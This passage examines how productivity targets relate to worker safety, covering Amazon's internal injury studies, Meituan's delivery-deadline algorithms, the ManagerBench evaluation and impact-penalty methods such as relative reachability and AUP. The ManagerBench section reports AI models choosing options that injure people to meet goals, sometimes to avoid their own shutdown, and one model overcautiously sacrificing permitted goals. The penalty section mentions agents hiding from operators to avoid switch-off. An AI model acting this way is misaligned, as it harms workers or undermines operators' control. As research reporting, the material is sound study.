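The time-off results have a similar weakness. The team estimated that every 15 extra hours of available leave reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. It also predicted that cutting unpaid leave from 40 hours a quarter to 26 would increase reported injuries by 25%. But people in pain use up their leave, so a low balance may result from injury as well as cause it.

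One of the team's checks found evidence against the idea that injuries rise simply because workers tire during a shift. Only 16.5% of injuries with a recorded time happened in the last two and a half hours of a shift, compared with the 20.8% the team would have expected if injuries were spread evenly around the clock. However, more than a quarter of injuries had no recorded time, and a back injury that develops over months has no meaningful time to record.

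According to the committee's staff, the factors most strongly correlated with injury included the number of items a worker processed per hour, the number of orders at the site, and the total weight the worker lifted.

### What Amazon did with the advice

The team first asked Amazon to keep the pause on disciplining workers over speed while it studied the effects, and apparently also to test more flexible time off at some warehouses. According to the August paper, leaders turned this down and wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity".

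The committee's staff concluded that Amazon had provided no evidence of adopting any of Soteria's recommendations. Their own evidence shows otherwise. The team proposed that if speed discipline returned, it should apply to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon told members of Congress in November 2020 that it had made this change, although it later went back to 5%. The August paper also records that Amazon had approved another proposal for 2021, under which workers would earn about three hours of unpaid leave each week instead of receiving a quarter's worth at once. The staff report doesn't mention this approval. (Approval doesn't prove that the change happened, either.)

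### How fast can pickers go if injuries may not rise?

The team had been looking for policies that would reduce injuries. After its first proposals failed, it looked instead for the highest output Amazon could get while keeping the likelihood of injury below a chosen level. It called this the "injury-productivity trade-off", a phrase the Senate staff later used as the title of their report.

This is constrained optimization, a search for the highest score among the options that respect a limit. The team's program adjusted eight variables to

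maximize rate × hours × headcount

subject to: likelihood of injury < *t*

where *t* is the limit. Each variable also had to stay within a set range, and the picking rate had to be close to what a second model predicted under the chosen conditions. The program therefore couldn't just name a high rate. It had to find working conditions in which people would reach it.

For pickers at robotics warehouses, with the limit at the existing level of injury, the program gave this answer:

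| | Existing conditions | Proposed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Items picked per hour | 283 | 341 |
| Likelihood of injury per worker | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of workers written up | 0.52% | 4.26% |
| Average balance of unpaid leave, per quarter | 7.4 hours | 52.7 hours |
| Voluntary time off per week | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Staffing, as a share of the maximum | 79% | 100% |
| Hours worked per day | 9.9 | 10 |
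| How full the storage bins are | 82% | 80% |
| Social distancing score | 90% | 92% |

(The existing rate was 282.5, which the Senate staff give as 282. The paper's chart calls the 0.5% a daily figure, but that would mean about one injury per picker per year, several times Amazon's total injury rate. A weekly 0.5% would fit much better.)

The rate rises by a fifth and the number of workers by 26%, so total output rises by about 53%. Each worker's risk of injury stays the same, so there would be about 26% more injuries in total but about 18% fewer per item. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether we count injuries per worker, per item or in total.

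The program raised write-ups eightfold, to above the 3.2% that the team reported for early 2020, even though the same paper linked write-ups to a doubling of injury risk. Presumably write-ups increased the predicted picking rate, and the extra leave offset the injuries they added. When a program maximizes output under a limit on injuries, staying well below the limit doesn't improve its result, so it can use a safety improvement to allow faster work.

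The invented warehouse shows the same effect. Suppose head office still rewards only speed but forbids more than 7 injuries per 100 workers. The manager picks 300 items an hour. New workstations then halve the injuries that happen at any pace, from 5 to 2.5. At 300 items there would now be only 4.5 injuries, but the manager can go up to 350 and be back at 7. Workers get all of the extra pace and none of the extra safety. (A penalty for each injury would work differently, and its effect would depend on its size.)

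Taylor's stated aim was also to maximize output within a limit on strain. In both cases, how well workers are protected depends on how the limit is set. Taylor's was supposed to come from studying fatigue, whereas the limit in this calculation was Amazon's existing injury level. The same program could have used a lower limit if Amazon's leaders had chosen one.

The calculation behind the figure of 341 is better evidence of what the leaders had asked for than of how fast anyone could safely pick. The proposed leave balance of 52.7 hours is higher than the 40 hours a worker received for the whole quarter. For packers, the program recommended working 2.3 times as fast, which the team admitted was not feasible for every packing job, because its data lumped different jobs together. The model also relied on data from January to June 2020, when almost everything about the warehouses was changing.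 The committee's staff saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

### Job rotation and slower robots

Between April and June 2021, Amazon ran a trial at a Washington warehouse in which pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders among them fell by 50%. Their average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start.

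If the results hold up, rotation helped both workers and output, much as shorter hours did in the munitions factories. But the trial covered one warehouse over about three months, and the Senate HELP Committee staff don't give the number of injuries behind the 50% drop. If cases fell from eight to four, chance could easily explain it. Amazon's 2022 safety report describes automated job rotation in "select buildings", but the company did not tell the staff whether that program grew out of the trial.

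In 2022 the Soteria team again found that faster picking and stocking was associated with more injuries at robotics warehouses. It proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelving unit reached a worker. In a separate analysis that year, Amazon's Business Intelligence team found "a strong correlation between injury and productivity metrics" at robotics sites but a weak one or none at several other types of warehouse. An Amazon witness later called that analysis unreliable because it did not account for factors such as workers' length of service.

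The proposed pause would have slowed the work directly. Amazon's leaders asked a different team to check the case for it.

### Core AI and the "frailty" of slow workers

That team, Core AI, consisted of Amazon economists, engineers and applied scientists. Heather MacDougall, then vice president for workplace health and safety, had asked it in April 2022 to audit Soteria's work. In July it began its own analysis of Soteria's data, which covered May 2020 to March 2022.

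Core AI disputed that speed had any statistically reliable causal effect on injuries. It found that faster workers got hurt less. People who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. Core AI attributed this to "frailty", which it defined as a worker's "intrinsic likelihood of injury". It suggested that some people are both slower, because they are less skilled, and more likely to get hurt whatever they do.

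This is a reasonable objection to parts of Project Soteria. If frail workers are slow, they will get more warnings for slow work and also have more injuries, so the warnings could look harmful even if they had no effect on injuries.

But frailty doesn't show that speed is safe. If it is real, it can hide the harm that speed does. Suppose a sturdy picker has a 3% risk of injury at 100 items an hour and 5% at 250, while a frail one has a 10% risk at 100 and 16% at 250. If the sturdy picker works at 250 and the frail one at 100, the faster worker has half the risk of the slower one, even though working at 250 instead of 100 raises each worker's risk by more than half.

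Core AI admitted that its data showed how many items workers processed but not how many Amazon expected them to process. It acknowledged that workers with high targets might rush and hurt themselves more often, which is the main charge against quotas, but its analysis couldn't test this.

Core AI's study also couldn't track workers over time. It compared each person's speed and injuries on the same day, so someone who hurt his back in the morning and struggled through the afternoon would count as a slow worker with an injury. Core AI conceded that some people may report injuries only after slowing down. A worker in Pennsylvania told the Senate staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour but could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder. In Core AI's data, his case might wrongly suggest that slow workers are more likely to get hurt.

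The staff also had an objection that would hold even if Core AI were right about frailty. Amazon's ergonomics handbook defines the field as "fitting the task to the human". On that view, a pace that injures the less sturdy workers is too fast for the people Amazon employs. Taylor instead looked for men who fitted the task.

Amazon stopped the proposed trial of slower robots on Core AI's recommendation. Comparing warehouses with and without the pauses could have tested the disputed effect far better than either team's statistics. Core AI asked instead for experiments that could reduce injuries "without substantially impairing productivity". It considered more paid breaks but settled on safety meetings, in which workers watch short videos about stretching, lifting and healthy eating. In a 2023 trial, workers in their first six months attended every two weeks instead of every four. Amazon concluded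 that the more frequent meetings reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders among these workers. The staff called the change superficial but had no data showing that it failed.

### Project Elderwand's limit on picking

Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, studied how many times a person can pick an item in one shift before the strain on the lower back becomes too great. Amazon's safety staff estimated the load on the spine over a ten-hour shift at a robotics warehouse and compared it with a recommended threshold. They put the upper limit at 1,940 picks per shift, or about 216 an hour with an hour of breaks.

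The average picker made 2,398 picks per shift, or about 266 an hour, and at some warehouses the number could exceed 3,000 per shift. The limit was at the high end of a range that started at 1,690 picks per shift. Some pickers had to make 350 picks an hour, which is 62% above the limit.

Project Elderwand estimated that keeping to 1,940 picks would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. That is also the percentage reduction in picks, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to picks. The same document also gives a rise in injury risk of 0.7% to 0.9% for every additional 100 items in a shift, which would mean that 458 fewer picks lower the risk by only 3% or 4%. The two figures may refer to different kinds of risk, but the document is undated and the committee's staff never received the calculations. The evidence that pickers were straining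 their backs is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of prevented injuries.

To enforce the limit, Project Elderwand proposed changing Amazon's existing "Mind & Body Moments" software, which shows workers an hourly prompt to stretch or breathe for 30 seconds. According to an internal document, these prompts had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders. The new version would track each worker's pace. If a worker was on course to exceed 1,940 picks in a shift, the software would stop assigning items until they had taken a break.

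The project team worried that starting this at 25 warehouses at once could have "a huge operational impact", so they proposed a small preliminary trial. They would judge the trial by how much it disrupted operations, and they said in advance that it would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

Amazon never enforced the limit. Its lawyers told the committee that the trial had shown the breaks to be ineffective. According to the testimony they cited, this was because the software sampled people's work in a way that could not hold them to the limit. The trial therefore could not show whether slower work is safer. Amazon could also have kept pickers under 1,940 without new software by lowering the rate it expected of them. Amazon's lawyers said an ergonomics manager had led the project, but he testified that he did not know whether the trial had taken place.

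Amazon says it chose other ways to protect pickers' backs. Its software now directs workers to store and pick more items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. If every pick strains the back 5% less, the limit rises from 1,940 to about 2,040, still well below the 2,398 that workers averaged.

Unlike the rests Taylor prescribed, Project Elderwand's limit would have reduced output, by about a fifth for the average picker. Amazon gave a technical reason for dropping it, and no available document records a decision to accept back injuries to maintain output.

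### Amazon's public reply

In December 2024, Amazon called the Soteria paper "analytically unsound" and said the company had never used it. Amazon pointed out that its own economists had found the study flawed. The judge in the Washington case had also heard testimony about the flaws before ruling for the company.

The criticism of Soteria's methods has merit, but it doesn't explain why Amazon's leaders rejected the first proposals in 2020. They did so two years before Core AI's report, and the reason on record is productivity. Amazon may have doubted the methods at the time, but it gave the committee no evidence of this. The claim that Amazon never used Soteria is also hard to reconcile with the temporary change from 5% to 3%, unless Amazon made that change for unrelated reasons.

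An Amazon spokeswoman said the company's expectations were "safe and reasonable", according to The Star's *Amazon disregarded internal warnings on injuries, US Senate investigation claims* (2024). Amazon said it bases them on what workers at a site achieve in a given week, so that it asks only for what most people show they can do. That is a fair response to the complaint that the targets are impossible, but it is weaker on safety, because by Project Elderwand's estimate the average picker was already 24% over the limit for the lower back.

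The Senate report has its own bias. Sanders, whose majority staff wrote it, had accused Amazon of "corporate greed" in the letter that opened the investigation. The staff saw three Soteria papers and one Elderwand document but never received the paper containing Soteria's first recommendations. When the staff write that they saw no evidence Amazon adopted a proposal, Amazon may have done nothing, or it may not have handed over the records. Amazon says it provided thousands of pages. The staff counted 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid workers. The documents included neither Soteria's data nor Core AI's, so the committee could not check which team had analyzed the injuries correctly.

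## Do AI systems put targets ahead of the people they direct?

Little in Amazon's quota system, as the Senate staff described it, needs artificial intelligence. Amazon says it bases expected rates on what workers at a site achieve in a given week, which a spreadsheet could calculate. The 5% cutoff for write-ups is a fixed rule. Managers decide which idle minutes to excuse, and Amazon's leaders decided to cancel the trial of slower robots. If the quotas injure people, the injuries result mostly from human decisions and simple arithmetic.

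But even simple arithmetic can push the pace up if this week's target depends on how fast people worked last week. Food-delivery apps in China have this problem on a much larger scale, and they use a trained model to help set the target.

Meituan, the largest of these companies, explained how it sets delivery deadlines in September 2021, according to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). Its software makes four estimates for each order and, by a fixed rule, uses the longest. A machine-learning model produces one estimate from the details of the order and local supply and demand. The other three, which Meituan calls "protection times", depend on conditions in the city, the usual length of each step, and the distance. Managers make other decisions themselves. One former station manager said the app assigned each rider at most 12 orders, but he could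 add more by hand.

### How a deadline can shrink by itself

Suppose that a delivery takes 36 minutes at a safe and legal pace, and that the app sets each new deadline at the riders' recent average time. Riders lose money if they are late, so they aim to arrive two minutes early. The fastest they can possibly go is 26 minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

With a deadline of 36 minutes, riders arrive in 34. The model learns from those trips and sets the next deadline at 34, so riders arrive in 32. After five updates, the deadline has fallen by ten minutes to 26 without anyone deciding to cut it, and riders can't go any faster.

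The forecast was two minutes too long at every step until the last, when it was exactly right. A developer who checked only its accuracy would think the model was at its best when the riding was most dangerous. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper calls a model performatively stable when its predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them, and it works out when repeated retraining leads to such a point. The 26-minute deadline meets this definition of stability, which does not take the riders' safety into account.

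The same loop can also slow riders down. If the app adds four minutes to the average, riders who now take 26 minutes get a deadline of 30 and arrive in 28. The next deadline is 32, and so on until they are back at 36 minutes with a deadline of 40. Whether riders speed up or slow down depends on whether the app adds more time than they leave as a safety margin. A heavier fine for lateness would probably make them leave a larger margin, which could turn a harmless formula into one that speeds everyone up.

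### Twenty-two minutes in two years

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of delivery work, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. The industry's average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

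Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) called this a "vicious cycle", in which riders raced to meet their targets, which were then cut again. That is the loop in the example, but there is better evidence that deadlines got shorter than that retraining shortened them. The station manager received the cuts as three "speed up" notices from Meituan, which sounds more like a management decision than a result of retraining. Better routes may also have saved time without anyone riding faster. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that improved software let four riders do work that used to take five. The companies refused to discuss their algorithms with *Renwu*, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from each cause.

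Delivery platforms had a commercial reason to want speed. Mao (2019) studied two months of 2015 orders from a delivery platform in Hangzhou and found that a delivery ten minutes earlier was associated with one more order a month from each customer.

Deadlines could lengthen as well as shorten. Riders interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) said they got about half an hour more in bad weather. They could also report a slow restaurant twice, for six extra minutes each time, but this didn't extend the deadlines of the other orders they were carrying. That matters because riders usually carry more than one. The 1,092 riders whom Mao, Tian and Liu surveyed for *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China* (2025) delivered an average of 39 orders in a ten-hour day, or one every 16 minutes.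 If each order takes the full 30 minutes that platforms typically allow, a rider has about two orders at a time, and a delay on one can make the other late.

### Did shorter deadlines cause accidents?

Freelance riders lost half the fee if they were even a minute late, according to *Renwu*. As with Taylor's differential piece rate, the penalty came all at once, when the rider was already rushing. One rider in Shanghai said he rode against the traffic on almost every order and saved about five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve his deliveries, but making fewer deliveries would cost him money under any piece rate, even one without deadlines.

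Shanghai's traffic police recorded roughly one delivery rider killed or injured every two days in the first half of 2017, or about 90 people. In the first half of 2019 they recorded 325 accidents, which killed five people and injured 324. The later figures include parcel couriers, but Meituan and its main rival Ele.me each accounted for about a third of the accidents, or roughly 215 together. The 2019 figures can't establish that shorter deadlines cause accidents, though Caixin took them as support for that view. The number of deliveries was also growing quickly, and the police did not report accidents per delivery or per kilometer.

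Later research has not settled the question. Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 sources in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*. One, a survey in Hangzhou, found that riders knowingly took dangerous risks, largely because of deadlines and the need for income. But most of the studies questioned riders only once and relied on their own accounts of their work. Mao, Tian and Liu found more illness among riders with longer hours and more deliveries, but the illnesses included COVID-19 and sunstroke, so this is weak evidence about deadlines.

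Tight deadlines very likely cause some crashes, since many riders describe running red lights to meet them. Nobody seems to have measured how many crashes they cause, or how many would remain if riders had more time but were still paid per delivery.

### From the "strictest algorithm" to red-light time

Meituan responded to the *Renwu* article within a day or so by promising riders eight more minutes per delivery. Ele.me added a button that let customers give riders five or ten extra minutes, and critics accused the company of shifting responsibility to its customers.

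In July 2021 seven government departments issued a guideline on riders' pay, insurance and deadlines. Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021) reported that platforms were told not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to relax delivery times. About six weeks later, Meituan published its rule of using the longest of four time estimates. The rule can stop the loop of faster riding and shorter deadlines only if at least one of the estimates doesn't depend on how fast people have been riding. An estimate based on how long each step usually takes would shrink along with riders' times, but one based on distance and a fixed speed would not. That November, riders told Seow and Zhang (2021), reporting for AFP, that the apps still penalized them for lateness and counted the restaurant's cooking time against them.

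Some of the changes made in 2026 address the loop more directly. Platforms now calculate arrival times from an average speed of no more than 15 kilometers an hour, however fast people ride, Sixth Tone reported in August. In parts of Suzhou, the app also extends the deadline by the time a rider spends at red lights, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). One rider there said he no longer needed to run red lights. The change removes the deadline as a reason for him to hurry, but he still earns more if he finishes sooner and takes another order.

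The platforms also replaced fines with points. Zhao Wenqi (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场* ("Late fines for riders end"), traces the change from Meituan's first trials with full-time riders in 2022. Riders now lose points for late deliveries, and those who lose too many must take training or stop accepting orders for a time. On November 26, 2026, China's official trade union federation announced that Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, the successor to Ele.me, had ended late fines altogether. They were among 18 platforms that had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers.

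China Ningbo Net's *算法治理落地* (2026) reports that in some trial cities, late orders rose by only about 0.8% without the fines, and complaints fell by 12%. So the fines had apparently done very little to reduce lateness. It is less clear that riders slowed down, because a suspension also costs them income and they may have kept up their pace to protect their points. Accident figures from the same cities would be much more informative than complaints.

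Meituan has also limited working time. Caixin's *China's Food Delivery Giants to Introduce Mandatory Rest Breaks for Riders* (2024) linked the change to the outcry over a 55-year-old rider who collapsed and died in Hangzhou. The app now suggests a rest after eight hours with orders and logs the rider out after twelve (Yun Fei, *美团推进算法治理优化*, 2026). The limit works even if the dispatch program has no information about fatigue, as a legal maximum on the picking rate would in the invented warehouse. Twelve hours is still a long day, and a rider may be able to keep working through another company's app.

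Meituan now considers safety when it assigns orders. Each rider has a safety score based partly on traffic violations and accidents, and Shanghai's market regulator (2026) told city legislators that this is the main score affecting who gets orders. But a crash penalizes the rider, not whoever sets the deadline, and the penalty gives riders a reason not to report minor accidents.

Meituan's work on restaurant delays looks more promising. In a trial, it gave restaurants free devices for managing orders and adjusted its dispatch rules, and riders' waiting time per order fell by 18%. *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (2021) had proposed a similar approach, dispatching orders to minimize riders' waiting while keeping customers' waits acceptable. Riders who wait less at the restaurant have less time to make up on the road, though the company could still cancel that gain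 by shortening the deadline.

### Language models in the manager's chair

A deadline model only predicts times, but large language models can read a description of a workplace and choose what to do. They could therefore take over some of the decisions managers make now. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested what these models choose when an operational goal conflicts with people's safety.

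Each scenario gives the model a goal, a measure of success and two options. In one, the model manages a farm and must choose between an option that achieves its goal but causes small injuries to workers and one that avoids the injuries but misses the goal. The scenarios also add pressures that human managers would recognize. The harm is statistically small and hard to trace, competitors already accept it, and the system may be replaced if it fails.

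Three language models wrote the scenarios, which cover eleven fields from agriculture to insurance. Twenty-five people rated a sample for harm and realism. The main test has 1,428 scenarios, all of the kinds that people saw as clearly harmful.

A model could score perfectly on the scenarios involving harm to people by refusing any option that damages anything. Simhi and colleagues therefore added 1,012 control scenarios in which achieving the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, which a sensible manager should accept. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the two sets, which is low if either one is low.

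| Model | Chose the option that spared people | Chose the goal when only objects suffered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% | 12.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 20.5% | 97.4% | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% | 67.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87.5% | 44.1% | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% | 22.7 |

(The table leaves out versions of Gemini and GPT-5 that did less reasoning.)

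Gemini had the best combined score but still chose to harm people in 44% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did, but in most of the control scenarios it protected furniture at the expense of its goal. Claude's mistake is better for workers, but an employer might soon switch to a model that gets more done.

When Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was more harmful, the models' ratings were close to people's, so a failure to recognize harm does not explain their harmful choices. This resembles the hypothetical manager who loses ten points per injury and still chooses a rate of 400 items an hour.

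When Simhi and colleagues added the words "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters" to the instructions, Gemini's rate of sparing people fell from 56% to 0.7%, GPT-5's from 87.5% to 76.4% and Claude's from 95.9% to 89.6%. Perhaps a model should follow its instructions, and these models were told that nothing else mattered. But employers write the instructions, and few would need to be so blunt if a milder emphasis on targets, which the experiment didn't test, had some of the same effect.

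The models chose between two written options, whereas a real manager could look for a third, such as a slower start or a change of equipment. The harmful option also often benefited the AI system, for instance by preventing its shutdown, so some choices may reflect that incentive more than pursuit of the target. Some responses suggested that the model was treating the scenario as a possible test. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for the much more capable ones in use at the end of 2026.

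A deployed system would also have different information from a model in the test. ManagerBench states the harm in the scenario, including the percentage of people affected. Meituan's station managers monitored late orders, bad reviews and complaints, and a language model that took over their job might be given the same numbers. Even a model that always avoided harming people in the test could then set a dangerous pace, unless someone also gave it the injury figures.

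## How does an impact penalty work?

Designers add an impact penalty to an objective to protect things that they did not think to list. The agent pays for changing the world at all, and the task reward has to be large enough to cover the changes that the task really needs. At each step, the agent's score is

score = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state we compare the actual state of the world with, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much score the agent loses per unit of difference. Lindner and colleagues point out that most proposals fit this form and differ in how they define its parts.

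Suppose the robot that has to carry a box past a vase gets 10 points for delivering the box and loses one for every step. The route over the vase takes two steps and the detour takes four, so without a penalty the robot scores 8 by breaking the vase and 6 by going around it. If a broken vase counts as one unit of deviation, any λ above 2 makes the detour the better choice. But if moving the box also counts as one unit, the detour is worth 6 − λ, and with λ above 6 the robot scores best by staying where it is.

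A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty on irreversible changes. A ban on them would be simpler but too rigid, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a broken egg can't be put back together, so the ban would rule out the omelette however much people wanted it.

### Choosing a baseline

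The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the robot started, but the world also changes on its own. In a test world from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the starting state can't be restored, so the robot receives a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, a behavior researchers call interference.

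Comparing the world with what it would be if the robot had never acted removes this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. Suppose a vase is moving toward the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so every moment it stays intact counts as a deviation. The robot's best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own results to return to the baseline.

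*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays intact whether the robot acts or not, so putting it back brings no benefit. However, a baseline that is updated at every step can miss delayed effects. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, and compare the results.

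Even this leaves a problem, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a robot that leaves the house to go to the store. If the robot leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the simulation, the robot receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't cancel that penalty. A deviation measure that counts changes in both directions would add a second penalty for closing the door, because doing so saves a vase that would otherwise break.

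| Baseline | What the robot's effect is measured against | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | Interference with changes that other people or natural processes cause |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the robot had never acted | Offsetting, including undoing the result of the task |
| Inaction from the previous step | The world if the robot had skipped its latest action | No reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion |

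The 2020 paper recommends returning to the baseline of inaction from the start, which makes the robot close the door. But the same baseline also makes it put the rescued vase back on the belt. According to Lindner and colleagues, people want an agent to undo what it did on the way to its goal, such as opening a door, but to preserve what the task was meant to achieve, such as an intact vase. None of these baselines makes that distinction. A designer can reward the robot for every moment the task stays done, but that gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off.

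Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, either. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for spilling it. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to know enough about driving to specify it.

In some environments, almost any action changes a great deal. A robot that walks across a field may slightly alter next month's weather, and a measure that compares the futures with and without the walk in detail would penalize the robot heavily. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead, because the walk changes which days will be rainy but hardly changes the chance of rain on any given day.

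### Measuring the difference

One way to measure deviation is by how easily the robot can return to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be how easily it can get from state x to state y. R is γⁿ if that takes n steps, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and 0 if the robot can never get there. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(actual state; baseline state). Breaking one vase makes the baseline state unreachable and raises the measure to its maximum of 1, so breaking more vases adds no penalty.

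Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here sₜ is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states s. For each s, we compare how easily the robot could reach s from the baseline with how easily it can reach s now. We count losses, treat gains as zero and take the average.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner and colleagues' method, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The value Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

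penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

In the second line, R(s, a) is the task reward. Because of the division, the size of the penalty doesn't depend on the units the designer used to score the auxiliary goals.

The vertical bars mean that AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. This matters when, for example, operators are about to switch the robot off to correct a mistake. By hiding, the robot would keep abilities that it would lose by doing nothing. AUP penalizes hiding because it counts this difference as a gain, while a measure that counts only losses would not penalize it. But Krakovna and colleagues note that AUP can also discourage an agent from making changes that people would welcome.

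Both formulas describe what the agent itself can do. The robot is penalized for breaking a vase because it can no longer bring about a world where the vase is intact, regardless of how the owner feels. Turner and colleagues argue that this works because abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to do what people really wanted.

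That argument leaves out whether a change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty based on the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Raising λ won't help, because a large enough increase will make the controller shut down the plant rather than switch to the heavier, harmless waste.

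### A small grid worked by hand

Researchers usually test these measures in gridworlds, simple worlds made of squares. A small one might have six squares in two rows of three. The robot starts in the top left corner, its goal is the top right corner, and the vase stands between them. If the robot steps onto the vase's square, the vase breaks. The goal is again worth 10 points and each step costs one, so the direct route scores 8 and the detour through the bottom row scores 6.

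A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The robot can be on any of the six squares when the vase is broken but on only five when it is intact, so there are 11 states in all. The robot can reach all 11 while the vase is intact, but once the vase breaks, it can reach only the six with a broken vase.

If γ is 1, R is 1 for a state the robot can reach and 0 for one it can't. Breaking the vase then gives a relative reachability penalty of 5/11, or about 0.45. If the baseline is inaction from the previous step, the robot receives this penalty once, because the vase then stays broken whatever it does.

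direct route: 8 − 0.45λ

detour: 6

The detour scores highest if λ is above 4.4. Much larger weights also work, because the robot could retrace every step of the detour and so incurs no penalty for it.

Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but less than twice as much. Suppose a hundred vases stand on shelves along the robot's path. Breaking one rules out every state in which that vase is intact, which is half of all states, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second rules out half of the rest and brings the penalty to 0.75. After ten, the penalty is above 0.999, and breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing. This happens because the penalty is based on the number of states, which doubles with each vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, which could correct this, but somebody would have to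 supply the weights.

In the earlier example with a single vase, suppose AUP gives the robot two auxiliary goals. One is to stand directly below the intact vase, where the robot could fill it with flowers, and the other is to stand in the top right corner. Each goal is worth 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of moves the robot needs, including the one it is about to make.

| First move | Worth of the flowers goal | Worth of the corner goal | Total change from staying put | Change divided by scale |
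|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, onto the vase | 0 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.56 |
| Down, to start the detour | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.154 | 0.11 |

Stepping onto the vase brings a penalty about five times as large as starting the detour does. Most of this penalty comes from losing the flowers goal, but 0.081 of it comes from getting closer to the corner, which harms nothing. The harmless move down also brings a penalty, because it makes one goal nearer and the other further away.

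The result depends on the auxiliary goals. Without the flowers goal, the penalties for the two moves would be 0.11 and 0.10, so breaking the vase would carry almost the same penalty as stepping to one side.

### The gridworld experiments

The first tests used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple agent for 10,000 rounds in each gridworld and repeated the training 20 times. They judged the agent by a score hidden from it, which was 1 for the behavior they wanted and 0 for the behavior they feared.

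| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability from the starting state | From inaction since the start | From inaction at the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Rescue the vase and leave it off the belt | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Push a box aside without wedging it in a corner | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

(The zero for the rescued vase is for γ below 1. With γ equal to 1, lifting the vase off the belt costs nothing, because the robot can put it back, and so there is nothing to offset.)

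The agent without a penalty mostly left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe, because it had no reason to do otherwise. The harm in those two tests came from the penalty, and a better baseline only removed a fault that a worse one had introduced. A penalty improved on having none in the box test. The unreachability measure failed that test with every baseline, because pushing the box in any direction makes the starting state unreachable.

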